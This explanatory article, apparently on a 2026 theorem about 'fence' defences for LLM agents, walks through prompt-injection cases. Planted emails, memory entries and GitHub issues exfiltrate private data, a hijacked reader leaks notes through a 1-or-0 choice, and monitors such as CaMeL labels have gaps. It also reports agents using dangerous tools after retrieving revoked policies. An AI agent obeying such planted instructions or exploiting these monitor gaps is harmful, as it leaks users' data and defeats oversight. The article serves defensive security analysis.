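| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
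| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

With the late fence, the agent can still send messages after it has read both the planted instruction and the secret. The middle fence protects the secret, which the agent reads only after the lock, but not any private data the agent started with, such as Alice's address from an earlier session. The injection can make the agent send that data between the email and the lock, a gap that only the early fence closes.

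Relative security comes from research on processors that guess which instructions they will need and run them early, which can expose secrets. On those processors, a barrier can go just before the code that would leak them. A planted instruction adds a new call that leaks data, and the model can make that call at any time after reading the instruction, so the barrier has to come before the model reads it.

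An agent that handles one request after another must eventually get its tools back. Dongol describes a loop in which the agent reads a private report each day, posts it to Alice's own workspace and then reads an email. The agent gets its tools back with each new report. On the second day, the first day's email is still in the context, so the model can follow instructions in it and send the new report to the attacker. Starting a fresh session before restoring the tools fixes this, because it empties the context. A fence in a long-running agent therefore depends on deleting untrusted text as well as withdrawing tools.

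Long-term memory can undo that deletion. In 2024 Rehberger showed that a document could make ChatGPT save an instruction to memory, which would then be loaded into every later conversation. In Dongol's model of this attack, the fresh session restores the tools and then loads the attacker's instruction into the context. The fence works again if the software treats loading the memory as another untrusted read.

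### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem applies only if the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. This excludes agents that choose each step as they go, such as Codex, FIDES and the main agent in AgentSys, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. A developer can still withdraw such an agent's tools when it reads untrusted text, as the simple version of FIDES does, but the theorem does not prove that this is secure.

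Each time the model obeys an instruction, it may make only one tool call, and the call's result does not enter the plan's data. If an injection can run a whole program, it can leak data without calling a tool. For example, if the plan is to read an email and send it back to its author, the injected program can replace the stored email with a secret, which the plan's next step then sends to the attacker. A fence that blocks only other tools does not prevent this. Dongol proves that a fence is enough if it also blocks the injected program from reading untrusted sources and the program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes.

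The theorem also requires that the attacker cannot see denied calls and that showing Alice an answer does not contact an outside server. Copilot broke the second condition in EchoLeak, when displaying an image contacted an outside server. Whether the model obeys must not depend on a secret or on the monitor's response. The basic theorem covers the content and order of messages, but not their timing.

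The theorem concerns only leaks. An injection that makes an agent delete Alice's files reveals nothing, so it would not violate relative security.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the fence theorem to hijacked actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can cause only sequences of actions that the reference agent could also perform for the same trusted inputs. Suppose Alice asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email also tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000, and the agent does, the second payment violates relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice.

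If the email instead tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, relative integrity allows the payment, because the reference agent would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her as payee. The guarantee therefore does not protect against a forged invoice, which also got past ARGUS.

### A reader that carries private data out

Dongol also tests the dual LLM design, in which an injection cannot add a tool call but can still change the reader's answer.

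In one example, the agent's plan is to read Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, have the reader write a reply based on both, and send that reply to the attacker. An honest reader would use only the email, but a hijacked reader quotes the notes, and the agent sends them. The agent makes exactly the calls Alice asked for, so it has relative integrity, but it is not relatively secure.

Labels like CaMeL's can stop this, because the reply inherits the notes' private label and the monitor blocks it. This works however the reader behaves, but the monitor also blocks an honest reply, because the reader had access to the notes when writing that too. The notes may still leak if the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages.

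Data labels can also miss a leak through the choice of action. In another example, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the reader's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows either, but a hijacked reader can choose between them based on the notes. Dongol models CaMeL's normal mode here. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this kind of leak, but Dongol has not modelled it.

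The reader can leak the notes only because the plan gave it both the notes and the email. A reader that received only the email could not leak the notes, but it also could not use them in its reply.

### What each approach prevents the agent from doing

Under a fence, an agent can use everything it reads to form an answer, but it cannot act on that answer with the withdrawn tools. If Alice asks the agent to read a colleague's email and reply, it can draft a good reply but cannot send it. With CaMeL, the agent can send the reply, but it cannot add a step if the colleague asks for something the planner did not foresee.

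Dongol's versions of real attacks show that a fence can block the user's task along with the attack. In May 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on an agent that had to look at the open issues in a user's public GitHub project. A planted issue made the agent publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. Withdrawing the tool for creating pull requests stops the attack, but the user had asked the agent to address the issues, which may also require a pull request. Similarly, a fence around the payment tool prevents a planted note from causing a second payment, but it also prevents the agent from paying the bill.

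A fence does even more harm to a customer support desk. In Dongol's example, a model checks whether an email contains the customer's credential, and the agent then sends the order details. An attacker writes that the model has already verified him, and the model accepts this. A fence would stop the attack by blocking every reply, so the desk could not help any customers. It is better to have the model only extract the credential and have ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

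Narrower rules can let the agent do more of its work. A monitor can allow payments only to Alice's usual billers, though an injection could still make the agent pay one of them twice. Alice can also approve messages after the agent has read the email, but she must approve the exact text. If she approves only the use of the email tool, a planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send something else first. Approving the exact text protects a message's contents, though an attacker who can measure when the message arrives may still learn something.

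Relative security does not measure these losses, because the reference agent runs under the same fence and loses the same tools. A monitor that denied every call would be perfectly secure under this definition. The closest measurement is from the FIDES tests, where hiding some of the untrusted text from the planner preserved more of the agent's work on average than letting the planner read everything and lose permissions.

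A fence also leaves the untrusted text where it can influence later work. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines a related problem, in which agents retrieve revoked policies from memory. Without a defence, the agent tried to use a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. When a second agent read the first one's notes on these 62 decisions, it repeated the dangerous choice 42 times. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13. The paper concludes that controlling what the agent reads works better than a guardrail on its tools. It studied outdated policies rather than an attacker's emails, but an injected instruction could spread through an agent's notes in the same way.

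Dongol also proves that if a filter leaves nothing in the untrusted text that the model would treat as an instruction, the agent behaves exactly like the reference agent and can keep all its tools. The proof assumes that the filter works, which a developer would have to establish separately, for instance by passing on only values of fixed types. Behaving like the reference agent does not protect against false values, because the reference agent would act on them too.
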